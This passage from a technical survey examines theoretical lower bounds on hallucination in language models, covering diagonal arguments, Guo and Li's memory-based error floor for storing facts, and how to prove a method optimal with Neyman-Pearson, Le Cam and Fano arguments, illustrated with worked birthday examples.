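| h₃ | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Right answer | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Model h₁ is wrong on every input, h₂ is wrong from s₂ onwards, and h₃ is wrong from s₃ onwards, so each model on the list is wrong on infinitely many inputs. More training doesn't help, because the list can include every stage of every model's training. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the argument to models that sample their answers, by making each model's most probable answer wrong on some input.

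If a program can list the models, as it can for models that run within a polynomial time limit, then a program can also compute the right answers, and a slower model could get them all right. If the list contains every computable function, no program can compute the right answers, because that program would be on the list and its answers would have to differ from its own. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) assumes in its proof that a program can list all computable models, which is impossible if every computable function counts as a model. The paper also concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", which does not follow from an infinite number of errors.

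Suzuki and colleagues explain that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. If users send the i-th input with probability 2^(−i), all the inputs after the twentieth together have a probability of about one in a million. A model that errs on all of these inputs and no others hallucinates about once in a million queries. Suzuki and colleagues compare this with data compression, where Shannon's theory lets a code fail on a very large number of sequences because those sequences hardly ever occur.

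They also prove a general result. For any right answers and any distribution of inputs, the hallucination probability can come as close to zero as desired, given enough correct training data from that distribution. Their proof uses a program that memorises every question and answer it sees and returns a blank for anything else. The blank counts as a hallucination here, as a refusal does in the diagonal argument. (For programs that may abstain, the relevant obstacle is computable inseparability, discussed earlier.)

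An alphabet of 27 characters gives about 214 trillion strings of up to ten characters. If all are equally likely and their answers may be anything, the no-free-lunch theorem implies that any learner with up to 107 trillion examples has an average error of at least 50% in the worst case. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that any useful guarantee must assume something about the structure of language, not that real models need this much data.

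### Which bound gives a number

Only the sample-complexity results give a minimum hallucination rate for a finite system that learns from patterns. The no-free-lunch theorem also gives numerical bounds, but only where there is no pattern to learn. The game and the diagonal argument give no minimum error rate for any finite test.

Rearranging Wu and colleagues' bound gives a lower limit on the error rate that a learner can guarantee from n examples. For their hard class, with d = 1,000,000 and n = 10 million, this limit is 0.23%. A method proven to have an error rate of at most 1% on every set in that class would therefore be within 0.77 percentage points of the best possible guarantee.

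Making the same comparison for a language model would require specifying a class that contains the true statements about the world and proving a lower bound for that class, since its VC dimension alone is not enough. The comparison would also apply only to a method that produces new statements as often as its source does. A method that reduces hallucination by staying closer to its training data doesn't meet that condition, so its rate could fall below 0.23% without contradicting the theorem.

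## Error floors from limited memory for facts

A model can be wrong even about facts in its training data. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (ICML 2026), Anxin Guo and Jingwei Li prove a lower bound on the errors caused by limited memory and construct a scheme that reaches it.

### Storing a set in too little space

Computer scientists faced this problem long before language models. Suppose a browser has to check web addresses against a list of a million dangerous sites but has no room to store the list. It can use a Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom introduced in 1970. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. It uses several hash functions, each of which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. For each listed address, these numbers pick positions in the row, and the filter sets the bits there to 1. To check a new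 address, the browser computes its positions and treats the address as listed if all of those bits are 1.

The filter always accepts a listed address, and it occasionally accepts an unlisted one because listed addresses happen to have set all of that address's bits. Its recall, the share of members it accepts, is therefore 100%. Its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it accepts. A Bloom filter with a false-positive rate of 1% needs about 9.6 bits per listed address, however long the addresses are. Carter and colleagues proved in 1978 that when members are a tiny share of all possible addresses, any filter with full recall and the same false-positive rate needs at least log₂ 100, or about 6.64, bits per listed address.

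Guo and Li treat a language model as a filter for facts. Out of u plausible statements, a random n are true, with no pattern among them, and the rest count as false. The model is trained on all n facts and then gives any statement a confidence score between 0 and 1. Its memory budget is the mutual information between its weights and the set of facts.

Recording a million facts exactly among a trillion plausible statements takes about 21.4 bits per fact, and more as the number of plausible statements grows. A model that may accept a small share of the falsehoods needs much less memory, and the amount levels off as the number of falsehoods grows.

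### The cost of a fact in bits

The theorem concerns the limit in which the number of facts grows and their share of all plausible statements shrinks to zero. The memory needed per fact is then the smallest possible KL divergence D(scores on facts ‖ scores on non-facts), among all pairs of score distributions that keep errors within the chosen limits. If the system only accepts or rejects statements, with recall a and false-positive rate b, this becomes

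bits per fact ≥ a log₂(a/b) + (1−a) log₂((1−a)/(1−b)).

| Recall | 10% false positives | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.32 | 6.64 | 9.97 |
| 90% | 2.54 | 5.51 | 8.50 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 2.33 | 3.98 |

At full recall, each tenfold reduction in the false-positive rate requires another 3.32 bits per fact. A rate of zero would require unlimited memory in this limit, even for a filter that misses half of the facts.

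Lowering recall to 90% reduces the memory needed by more than 10%. Choosing nine facts in ten beforehand and storing only those would take 0.9 × 6.64 = 5.98 bits per fact. The optimum is 0.47 bits lower because an optimal scheme does not fix in advance which facts to forget. Specifying a random tenth of the facts takes h(0.1) = 0.47 bits per fact, and a scheme that forgets whichever facts are inconvenient to store does not need those bits.

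Xu and colleagues turn the relationship around and bound the false-positive rate for a given memory. Converted from nats to bits, their theorem gives

b ≥ 2^(−(R + h(a))/a)

for a budget of R bits per fact. At 5.51 bits and 90% recall, the bound is 0.999%, in agreement with the table. It falls just short of 1% because the proof drops a small term. With only 2 bits per fact, the lowest possible false-positive rate is 25% at full recall, 15% at 90% recall and 1.6% at 50% recall.

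These figures hold approximately even when true statements are not extremely rare. Xu and colleagues give the example of birthdays, where one candidate date in 365 is true. For facts scattered at random with that density, full recall with 1% false positives requires at least 6.46 bits per fact instead of 6.64.

### Both halves of the proof

A counting argument gives the lower bound for full recall, where the model accepts every fact. If the model also accepts 1% of the falsehoods, its memory has narrowed the statements that could be facts from u to about u/100. For n facts, this takes at least n log₂ 100 bits.

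The general proof lets the model miss facts and give scores other than yes and no. By the data-processing inequality, the scores of all the statements together cannot contain more information about the facts than the weights do. Once all the scores are known, the remaining uncertainty about the set of facts is at most the sum of what remains about each statement given its own score. Subtracting this sum from the entropy of the whole set gives

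memory per fact ≥ I(X;S)/p − log₂(8n)/(2n).

Here X records whether a randomly chosen statement is true, S is its score, and p = n/u is the share of statements that are true. With a million facts, the last term is about 0.00001 bits. As p shrinks, I(X;S)/p approaches the KL divergence, because facts become so rare that the distribution of scores across all statements is almost the same as the distribution for non-facts. The memory needed then depends on how much the distribution of scores for facts differs from the one for non-facts.

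To prove achievability, Guo and Li use a random codebook, much as Shannon did. The codebook is like a numbered book in which every page lists a score for each plausible statement, filled in at random with the right overall mix of scores. If D is the optimal KL divergence, a given page suits a given set of facts with probability about 2^(−nD). A book with slightly more than 2^(nD) pages can therefore have a suitable page for every possible set. The model stores only the page number, which takes about nD bits. The book does not count towards the memory budget because it does not depend on the facts.

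Guo and Li also give a more concrete construction for a filter that accepts or rejects statements. Suppose the false-positive rate is 1/101, just under 1%. A hash function turns each statement into a row of m whole numbers from 0 to 100. The builder then searches for another such row, not all zero, so that for at least 90% of the facts, multiplying the two rows entry by entry and adding the results gives a multiple of 101. The filter stores this row and accepts every statement for which the sum is a multiple of 101. For a non-fact, all 101 remainders are equally likely, so it passes with probability 1/101. About 0.83 stored numbers per fact are enough, at 6.66 bits each, or 5.52 bits per fact. They describe the construction as inefficient in practice, but it shows that no stronger lower bound can exist for this problem.

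### Why the optimal model is confidently wrong

Language models are trained on log-loss, which is −ln x for a true statement given confidence x and −ln(1−x) for a false one. Guo and Li prove that the optimum under this loss is unique. With B bits of memory per fact, the optimum assigns the same high confidence to every fact and to a fraction 2^(−B) of non-facts, and zero confidence to all other non-facts.

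With 2 bits of memory per fact, a quarter of the non-facts get the same score as the facts. If the loss weights facts and non-facts equally, that score is 80%, because four out of five statements with this score are true in a test with equal numbers of each. The average losses on facts and non-facts add up to 0.63 nats.

The model could instead use the same 2 bits to recognise only half of the facts while accepting 1.6% of the non-facts. The rejected statements would then include many forgotten facts, so the model could not give them a score of zero, because a zero on a true statement makes the loss infinite. The best score for them would be 34%. Giving that score to so many non-facts adds a lot of loss, and the total comes to 1.02 nats. Log-loss is therefore lower when the model remembers every fact and hallucinates some others.

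No threshold can remove the resulting false positives without also rejecting every fact, because a threshold of 80% or lower accepts all the facts and a quarter of the non-facts, while a higher one rejects everything. Declining half the accepted statements at random would give 50% recall with 12.5% false positives, but a filter built for 50% recall could reach 1.6% with the same memory. A model can thus be optimal for log-loss but far from optimal for a user who would rather hear "I don't know" more often.

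### How close trained models come

To test the theory, Guo and Li trained two-layer transformers with between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters to recognise 15,145 "facts", which were random strings of 15 letters. Each of the 30,000 rounds of training used all the facts and an equal number of fresh non-facts. Some non-facts ended up with the same high confidence as the facts, as the theorem predicts. The KL divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% above the minimum for the models' losses.

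In one run, the scores carried 1.81 bits per fact, about 12% more than the 1.61 bits needed to achieve the same losses. At the theoretical optimum, 29% of non-facts receive fact-level confidence with 1.81 bits and 33% with 1.61 bits, so using the information perfectly would have lowered this error rate by only about four percentage points. However, the scores show only part of what the weights retain. A network could store more information about the facts without using it, and its true distance from the optimum would then be larger than 12%.

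The overhead stayed between 12% and 20% when facts made up 0.3% or 3% of all plausible statements, and rose to between 40% and 45% at a share of 30%. Guo and Li attribute the rise to changes in how training proceeds. Another cause is that the formula no longer measures memory at that density. A complete record of the facts would take only 2.94 bits per fact, yet the measured divergence in one run was 3.86. (The paper lists its main runs under the 0.3% share, which does not fit 15,145 strings out of 26¹⁵, but the formula is accurate at either density.)

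They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with two billion parameters, using LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small adapter of added weights. Each adapter had to recognise 10,000 facts, either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs (book identification numbers). The false ISBNs had realistic opening digits and valid check digits. Across twelve runs, the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum, with no clear difference between random numbers and ISBNs.

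Guo and Li conclude that pretraining speeds up learning without changing the limit. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it sets the scores against the best possible scores for the same losses. It therefore does not show whether knowledge from pretraining reduced the amount the adapter had to store.

### How many bits a parameter holds

Computing a particular model's error floor from the theorem requires knowing its memory budget. Guo and Li's small transformers stored close to 2 bits per parameter. The Qwen adapters stored only 0.17 bits per trained parameter at the larger size and 0.27 at the smaller.

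The low figures for the adapters are partly due to how Guo and Li trained them: they adapted only attention layers and went through the facts 80 times. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter for adapters on a small model after very long training. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, adapters on the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, stored 2.27 bits per parameter, while adapters of about the same size on the attention layers stored 0.53.

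Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, developed the method that Tan and colleagues used. They trained models on sequences of random tokens, which a model can only memorise. If a trained model allows such a sequence to be compressed below its entropy, the number of bits saved measures what the model has memorised. The total saving grows with training data and then levels off. Across models with up to about 7 million parameters, the plateau averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for 16-bit weights and 3.83 for 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added little.

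Training time also affects these estimates. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that a model stored 2 bits per parameter when it saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier experiments understate capacity because of short training and poorly tuned settings. In their own tests, the number of random facts that a one-layer transformer could recall perfectly grew exponentially with its width.

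That growth does not contradict limits on bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues report separately the embedding table, which has a row of trainable numbers for every entity and grows with the number of facts in their experiments. The information in independent random facts grows at least in proportion to their number. The rest of the network grows too slowly to keep up, so the table must hold most of that information.

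*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for its small transformers, and notes that such measurements show storage that a model achieved, not the most it could achieve. This matters for a lower bound. The only ceiling that follows from the hardware alone is the size of the weights, usually 16 bits each. For a model with one parameter per fact, the choice of figure decides almost everything:

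| Assumed memory per parameter | Lowest false-positive rate at full recall |
|---|---|
| 0.8 bits | 57% |
| 2 bits | 25% |
| 3.6 bits | 8.2% |
| 16 bits | 0.0015% |

Only the last row gives a floor proven for every method of training such a model. The floors in the other rows would hold if no training method could store more than the experiments found.

For many kinds of fact, large models have far more than one parameter per fact. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 2.4 billion random facts with full recall and 1% false positives if it stored nothing else. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the link between model size and factual knowledge to estimate how many parameters closed models have.

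Guo and Li argue that the memory available for random facts is much smaller than a model's total memory, because training favours patterns that lower the loss on many examples. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented profiles. A model with 253 million parameters reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in training, while one with 7.2 million got almost all of them wrong. Size clearly helped, but the remaining errors may come from too few appearances in training as well as too little memory. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) likewise relates factual recall to both model size and how often a topic occurs.

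### Competition between rules and facts

Xu and colleagues study this competition in a world that has rules as well as arbitrary facts. "Alice's father is Bob" and "Bob's mother is Carol" are atomic facts, which a model can only memorise. That Carol is Alice's grandmother is a composite fact, which a model can derive from the other two if it knows the rule. Training shows the model some of the true statements, and the information it retains about this training set splits exactly into three parts:

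- information about the rules;
- information about the atomic facts, given the rules;
- information about which true statements happened to be in the training set.

The split follows from the chain rule for mutual information, since the rules, the atomic facts and the selection of examples together determine the training set. The last part contributes nothing to telling true from false. If a model has a total of C bits and must recall all n₁ atomic facts, its false-positive rate on atomic statements is at least

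2^(−(C − C_rule − C_gen)/n₁),

where C_rule is the least information that learning the rules requires, by Fano's inequality, and C_gen is the least information about the selection of examples that the gap between training and test error implies. (As before, this is for very rare facts, and it gives the result in bits.)

Suppose a model has 6.64 million bits for a million atomic facts, which gives a floor of 1%. If learning the rules takes one million of those bits, the floor doubles to 2%. The C_gen term is usually small. For example, with a million true statements, half of them in training, a gap of 10 percentage points accounts for only about 3,600 bits. Rules also save memory, because a model that has learned them doesn't need to store composite facts one by one.

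Xu and colleagues trained transformers with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters on artificial facts of this kind. Every training set contained all the atomic facts. They set the acceptance threshold at the lowest probability that a model gave to any true statement, then counted the false atomic statements that passed. With the number of training facts held constant, models that had to learn 6,400 rules generally accepted more falsehoods than models of the same size with 16 or 256 rules. Small and medium-sized models did best with an intermediate share of composite facts in training, whereas the largest were less sensitive to that share.

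The pattern fits the theory, but the threshold could also explain it. The threshold depends on the true statement, atomic or composite, that a model handles worst. A model that derives composite facts poorly therefore gets a low threshold and accepts more false atomic statements, even if it has memorised the atomic facts well. Xu and colleagues call the experiments qualitative evidence because they did not measure the three kinds of information directly.

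They also analyse a deliberately simple model that represents all facts as points on a line and fits a single bell curve to them. Atomic and composite facts cluster in different places, so the region the model classifies as fact must be wide to cover both. If the centres are 2 units apart and the spreads are 0.5 and 0.71, recalling 90% of each group forces a false-positive rate of at least 92% with any training mix. This floor comes from allowing only one centre, and a more flexible model with the same memory could avoid it.

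### From false positives to hallucinations

A false-positive rate divides the falsehoods that a system accepts by all the falsehoods put to it, whereas the hallucination rate divides them by everything it accepts. If a share d of the queries concerns true statements, then

hallucination rate = b(1−d) / (b(1−d) + ad).

The same filter can therefore look excellent or useless depending on what people ask. For full recall, the formula gives:

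| Queries about true statements | Hallucination rate at 1% false positives | Bits per fact for a 1% hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 6.6 |
| 1% | 50% | 13.3 |
| 1 in 365 | 78% | 15.1 |

Calibration also depends on the mix of queries. In the earlier example with 2 bits per fact, a score of 80% was accurate when half of the queries concerned facts. If 1% do, only 4% of the statements with that score are true.

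The theorem weights all false statements equally, but users ask about some falsehoods much more than others. A model that uses its memory to reject common misconceptions could have a lower hallucination rate in use than the table shows. The theorem also simplifies by assuming a closed world, in which a true statement missing from the training data counts as false, so a correct guess about a stranger's birthday would count as a hallucination. The bound does not cover retrieval, because retrieval adds memory outside the weights.

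When a question has many possible answers, a model has more chances to accept a wrong one than in a true-or-false query. Suppose a model stores people's birthdays in a filter that always accepts the right date and accepts each wrong date with 1% probability. For each person, the filter accepts an average of 3.6 wrong dates along with the right one. If the model picks one of the accepted dates at random, it is wrong 73% of the time. If it answers only when the filter accepts a single date, it is never wrong about people in its training data, but it answers only 2.6% of questions about them.

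A model can do much better by using the fact that everyone has exactly one birthday, which the random-fact setting leaves out. A hash construction like the one above can store a date for each known person in about 8.5 bits and return it without error. It also returns a date for every stranger, so the model needs another 6.64 bits per known person to recognise 99% of strangers as strangers.

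## What a complete optimality proof requires

An optimality proof usually proceeds in three steps, according to *Chapter 1* of Kandasamy's lecture course on learning theory. The first is to define the problem, the second is to design a method and prove an upper bound on its error, and the third is to prove a matching lower bound that holds for all methods. The example below is small enough to complete all three steps by hand.

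### One proof from start to finish

Suppose people ask a system for birthdays. For 70% of queries, the system has stored the correct date and outputs it. For the other 30%, it outputs a random date, and the true date is equally likely to be any of 365. The system has no direct way to distinguish the two kinds of query, but a noisy signal fires for 90% of queries with a stored answer and 5% of those without one.

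| Signal | Share of queries | Error rate if the system answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | 63% held + 1.5% missing = 64.5% | 2.3% |
| Silent | 7% held + 28.5% missing = 35.5% | 80.1% |

Answering every query gives an error rate of 29.9%, while answering only when the signal fires gives an error rate of 2.3% at 64.5% coverage. This result is the achievability half of an optimality proof.

For the converse, suppose another rule uses the same signal and has the same coverage. If it answers a share x of all queries where the signal is silent, it must decline an equal share where the signal fires. This replaces answers that have a 2.3% risk of error with answers that have an 80.1% risk, so the hallucination rate rises, from 2.3% to 3.5% when x is one percentage point. Randomizing the choice of which queries to answer only changes x, so it does not help. Giving a different date from the one produced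 does not help either, since any other date is right at most 0.2% of the time. The rule is therefore exactly optimal at 64.5% coverage.

This swap is the core of a lemma that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. It concerns tests that accept or reject a hypothesis, and it uses the likelihood ratio, which is how likely an observation is if the hypothesis is true divided by how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. Among tests with the same rate of wrong rejections, the one that accepts when this ratio is high enough has the lowest rate of wrong acceptances. In the example, the ratio is about 18 when the signal fires, because it is about 18 times as likely to fire for a right date as for a wrong one. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) applies the lemma to abstention. A threshold on the ratio is equivalent to Chow's threshold on the probability of being right, so the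 lemma also covers signals with many levels.

Now suppose a method using this signal reports a 3% hallucination rate at 60% coverage. The best rule at that coverage answers a random 93% of the queries on which the signal fires, and its error rate is still 2.3%. If the reported figures are exact, the optimality gap is about 0.7 percentage points. The gap in coverage is about 5 percentage points, because a rule allowed a 3% error rate could answer 65.1% of queries.

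### How the conclusion fails without each condition

The figure of 0.7 points depends on everything the example fixed. Changing one thing at a time gives a different verdict on the same report of 3% at 60% coverage:

| Change to the problem | Lowest error rate at 60% coverage | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 0.7 points |
| The method has a second, independent signal of the same quality | 1.1% | 1.9 points |
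| The system holds 90% of the answers | 0.6% | 2.4 points |
| The system holds 50% of the answers | 23% | the report is impossible |
| The 3% is a share of all queries | 2.3% | 2.7 points |

A complete optimality proof has to cover every scheme, including randomised rules. A rule that never randomises can only have a coverage of 0%, 35.5%, 64.5% or 100% here, so to answer at least 80% of queries it must answer all of them, with a 29.9% error rate. That is optimal only among rules that never randomise. A rule that answers whenever the signal fires, and 44% of the time when it is silent, has a 17.4% error rate at 80% coverage. Franc and colleagues include randomised rules by letting a rule answer each query with any probability between 0 and 1.

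A complete optimality proof must specify what information the decision rule can use. A second signal halves the floor, and the output itself can also provide information. If the system produced "1 January" whenever it lacked the answer, a rule that used both the date and the signal could decline every 1 January and cover 69.8% of queries without error. The 2.3% floor holds only if the date carries no information about whether the system had the answer.

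A complete optimality proof needs a lower bound at the method's own coverage. No rule using this signal has an error rate below 2.3% at any coverage, but at 80% coverage the lowest possible error rate is 17.4%. A method with a 17.4% error rate at 80% coverage is therefore optimal, although comparing it only with the 2.3% floor would suggest that it is 15 points from the optimum.

A complete optimality proof must specify the distribution of queries, because a bound proved for one workload can't be relied on for another. With the same signal at 60% coverage, the floor is 0.6% if the system holds 90% of the answers that people ask for, and 23% if it holds 50%.

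The error rate in the proof is the share of answered queries that the model gets wrong, as in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026). If the method's 3% error rate is instead a share of all queries, 5% of its answers are wrong, because it answers 60% of queries.

A correct lower bound can still have constants too loose to support an optimality claim. Kotte's bound on abstention uses only the 29.9% base error rate and allows zero errors at 60% coverage, so the method's gap from the optimum could be anything from zero to 3 points. Supporting a claimed gap of 0.7 points requires a lower bound accurate to a few tenths of a point.

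### Le Cam's two-point method

The swap works because we know the probability of error for each signal. In most learning problems we don't, because the data come from an unknown distribution and a method must do well on every possible one. The simplest tool for such problems, named after the statistician Lucien Le Cam, uses only two distributions. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) describes the idea as finding two well-separated parameter values that produce nearly indistinguishable data. A method that did well on both distributions would have to tell them apart, which can't be done reliably from such data.

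Let p₀(y) and p₁(y) be the probabilities of seeing data y in the two worlds, and let L₀(a) and L₁(a) be the losses from giving answer a in each. Suppose no answer suits both worlds, so that L₀(a) + L₁(a) ≥ Δ for every a. The proof takes three steps:

1. The worse of a method's two expected losses is at least their average, ½ Σ [p₀(y)L₀(a) + p₁(y)L₁(a)], where the sum runs over all possible data and a is the method's answer to y.
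2. Replacing both probabilities with the smaller of the two can only lower the sum, which leaves at least (Δ/2) Σ min(p₀(y), p₁(y)).
3. The remaining sum is the overlap between the two distributions. It equals 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two worlds give to any event.

The worst-case loss is therefore at least (Δ/2)(1 − TV), which is the form given in Han's *Lecture 7* (2021). Like Fano's inequality, the bound also holds for randomised methods.

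Suppose someone was born on either 3 May or 5 March, because people confuse the day with the month. Five independent records each give the right date with probability 60% and the other date otherwise. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, so Δ is 1. The total variation distance between the distributions of the records under the two dates is 0.365, which gives a lower bound of 31.7% on the error rate. Going with the majority of the records is wrong with exactly that probability whichever date is true, so the method proves that this rule is exactly optimal here.

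With more complicated data, the total variation distance (TV) is hard to calculate because it does not split into a contribution from each observation, whereas KL divergence adds up over independent observations (Balakrishnan and Tong, 2020, *Lecture 15*). Proofs therefore usually replace TV with an upper bound based on the KL divergence D, measured in nats. Scarlett's *Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning* gives two such bounds, Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(D/2), and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−D)). Each record in the example contributes 0.081 nats to D.

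| Records | True floor | Floor by Pinsker | Floor by Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31.7% | 27.5% | 21.1% |
| 25 | 15.4% | none | 3.4% |

With 25 records, the convenient versions make an optimal method look at least 12 points from the limit.

The proof must also account for abstention. If "I don't know" incurs no loss, it is a perfect answer in both worlds, so Δ and the lower bound are zero. Assigning a positive loss to abstention makes the bound positive again. If that loss is 0.2, the losses from abstaining in the two worlds add up to 0.4, and with five records the expected loss is at least 0.127. The true minimum is 0.193, which a system reaches by answering only when all five records agree.

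The main impossibility theorem of Wu and colleagues, described earlier, rests on a two-point argument. If the learner chose the right model at least two-thirds of the time in both worlds, the probability of its choosing a given model would differ between them by at least one-third. But only a repeated example can distinguish the worlds, and a repeat happens at most a quarter of the time. The total variation distance is therefore at most one-quarter, and no such learner exists. (Each "world" in this proof is a random draw from a family of worlds, a common extension of the method.)

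### More than two worlds

A two-point lower bound, which compares only two possible distributions, can understate how hard a problem is. One example is estimating the entropy of a distribution over k symbols from n samples, which someone computing a Fano floor might need to do. *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (2014) proves that the best two-point bound on the error is of order (log k)/√n. According to Han, the true error also includes a term of order k/(n log n). With a million symbols and a million samples, and ignoring constants, the two-point bound is 0.014 and the missing term is 0.072.

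The multi-hypothesis Fano method uses many worlds at once. Scarlett and Cevher divide it into three steps:

1. Choose M worlds far enough apart that an output accurate enough for one of them identifies it. Pick one at random.
2. Apply Fano's inequality, which gives a probability of misidentifying the world of at least 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M, where I is the information in bits that the data carry about the world.
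3. Find an upper bound on I, usually by adding up the information in each observation.

The proof should use many worlds that produce similar data, so that they are hard to tell apart, but the right outputs must still differ between them. These requirements conflict, and Scarlett and Cevher call the choice of worlds "somewhat of an art".

The addition in the last step also assumes that the observations are independent once the world is fixed. Suppose one document contains a random number from 1 to 365, and another contains the sum of that number and the day of the year on which someone was born, starting again from 1 after 365. Neither document alone carries information about the birthday, so adding their contributions gives zero bits and an apparent floor of 99.7%. Together they reveal the date, so the true floor is zero. A related difficulty arises when a system chooses each search after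 reading earlier results, because the worlds are no longer equally likely once it has seen some results. Versions of the sum exist for this case, but their terms are often hard to calculate.

The constants in Fano's method can also be very loose. Suppose a system has to identify one of 2²⁰ people, about a million, from 15 yes-or-no answers. The answers carry at most 15 bits, so Fano's method gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 16/20, or 20%. But 15 binary answers can lead to at most 2¹⁵ different guesses, so the system is right for at most one person in 32, and the true minimum error rate is 96.9%. If the system may be wrong half the time, Fano's method gives a minimum of 9 questions, but the true minimum is 19.

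### Average case and worst case

A method can be optimal on average but far from optimal in the worst case, or the reverse. In the example with five records, suppose that the true date is 3 May for 90% of the people. The rule with the lowest average error ignores the records and always answers "3 May", because even five records for 5 March do not outweigh the prior. It is wrong 10% of the time overall, but always wrong about people born on 5 March. The majority rule has the lowest possible worst-case error, 31.7%, but its average error is also 31.7%, more than three times the minimum.

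*On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) derives Le Cam's inequality as a bound on average loss, which implies the worst-case bound because the maximum loss is never below the average. But the average is over worlds that the prover chose for their difficulty, and real queries need not resemble them. A worst-case bound of 31.7% therefore does not rule out a method with a 25% error rate on real queries, or show that a 32% error rate on them is good.

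### Grades of optimality

An exact result, like the one for the noisy signal, shows that no method can do better on the stated problem. Many results described as "optimal" are weaker than this.

Some results show that a method is optimal only up to a constant factor. Han applies the two-point method to estimating the mean of a normal distribution from one observation, and obtains a lower bound of 0.332σ² on the squared error, where σ² is the variance. Reporting the observation itself has a squared error of σ², so the bound proves that this estimate is within about a factor of three of optimal. The estimate is exactly optimal in the worst case, but proving that takes a sharper argument. A factor of three matters a lot for hallucination, because a method with a 7% error rate would count as optimal up to that factor when the lower bound is 2.3%.

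A method is optimal in rate if its error falls as fast as possible as the data grow, up to a constant factor. This standard rules out some natural methods. If n observations are spread evenly over an interval of length 1 with an unknown starting point, estimating the start from their average gives a squared error of 1/(12n). Balakrishnan and Tong derive a lower bound of order 1/n², and the smallest observation attains that rate. With 1,000 observations, its squared error is about 42 times smaller than the average's. A method with the optimal rate may still be far from optimal at a particular sample size, because the constants could be large. The guarantee for the learner of Wu and colleagues is weaker than rate optimality because it has an extra logarithmic factor, which is 4.6 at a 1% hallucination rate.

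A method may also be optimal only within a restricted family. Heng and Soh keep a classifier fixed and look for the best rule for deciding which of its predictions to accept. They prove that the classifier's highest output probability is an optimal score if, for every input, it equals the true probability that the prediction is correct. Ordinary calibration requires this only on average over inputs with the same score. On the mixed workload described earlier, a model that reported 79.5% confidence for all 1,000 queries would be calibrated in the ordinary sense, but its score could not separate easy queries from hard ones. Even a perfect score would not rule out a different classifier that makes fewer errors with the same evidence.

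### Why free-form text is hard

In the birthday example, the possible answers were known and exactly one was right. For a biography or a medical explanation, nobody has a complete list of the true statements. Wu and colleagues treat the set of facts as an abstract object and note that a characterisation of valid statements is often missing. Without one, we cannot establish which outputs are errors, so we cannot fix Δ in Le Cam's method or choose well-separated worlds in Fano's.

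The floor depends on how vague an answer may be. For a stranger's birthday, it is 99.7% if the system must name the day. It drops to 91.5% if "in March" also counts as a correct answer, and to about 50% if "in the first half of the year" does, even though the system knows no more about the birthday. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of Fano's inequality for approximate answers, which replaces the number of possibilities, M, with M/N, where N is the largest number of possibilities that a single answer can cover. Using it requires fixing in advance how vague an answer may be, and free-form text has no natural limit on vagueness.

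A response also contains many claims that depend on one another. Suppose each of ten claims in a biography has a 10% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, about 65% of biographies contain at least one. If the errors all come from confusing two people with the same name, so that all ten claims are false together, only 10% do. The error rate per claim is 10% in both cases, so a lower bound on that rate does not determine how many responses contain an error. Coverage is also ambiguous, because a system can drop three doubtful claims and still answer the question.

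Finally, an average-case bound needs a prior, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be. The birthday example used a uniform prior over 365 dates. For an unfamiliar person's nationality, a uniform prior over 195 countries gives a floor of 99.5% without other evidence, but if 80% of the people users ask about are American, the floor is 20%. A worst-case bound needs no prior, but it still needs a list of possible worlds. If the list allows every assignment of true and false, the no-free-lunch theorem gives a high floor that may have little to do with real questions. A shorter list gives a more relevant floor, but each omitted world then needs a justification.

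## Whether distance from the limit can be measured

The noisy-signal example supplied every probability, so the optimality gap could be calculated as 0.7 percentage points. For a real system, someone has to estimate both the floor and the system's error from data, and an inaccuracy in either estimate changes the calculated gap.

It is much easier to show with data that a system is far from optimal than to show that it is close. If any rule reaches a 5% error rate with the same evidence and coverage, the minimum achievable error rate is at most 5%. The linear probe that recovered words Qwen had failed to output revealed a large gap in this way. But if every known rule has an error rate above 5%, that doesn't prove the minimum is above 5%, because a better rule may exist.

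### Certifying mutual information

A distribution-free, high-confidence lower bound on the mutual information I(X;Y) is a number computed from N samples of X and Y that, whatever their distribution, is at most I(X;Y) with 99% probability. McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that, with at least 50 samples, any such bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with 96% probability. For a million samples, this limit is 32.6 nats, or 47 bits, even if X and Y share thousands of bits. Certifying 100 bits would take at least 90 trillion samples.

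To see why, let X be a random string of 100 bits and Y an exact copy, so that they share 100 bits. In a second case, the strings come from a fixed but unknown list of 10¹⁴ entries, so X and Y share only 46.5 bits. A million draws from the list contain a repeat about 0.5% of the time, and without a repeat they are indistinguishable from draws in the first case. A lower bound computed from these draws that is almost always valid in the second case must therefore almost always be at most 46.5 bits in the first case too. The general proof extends this to any distribution by replacing its rarest outcomes with a list whose length is of order N² for N draws.

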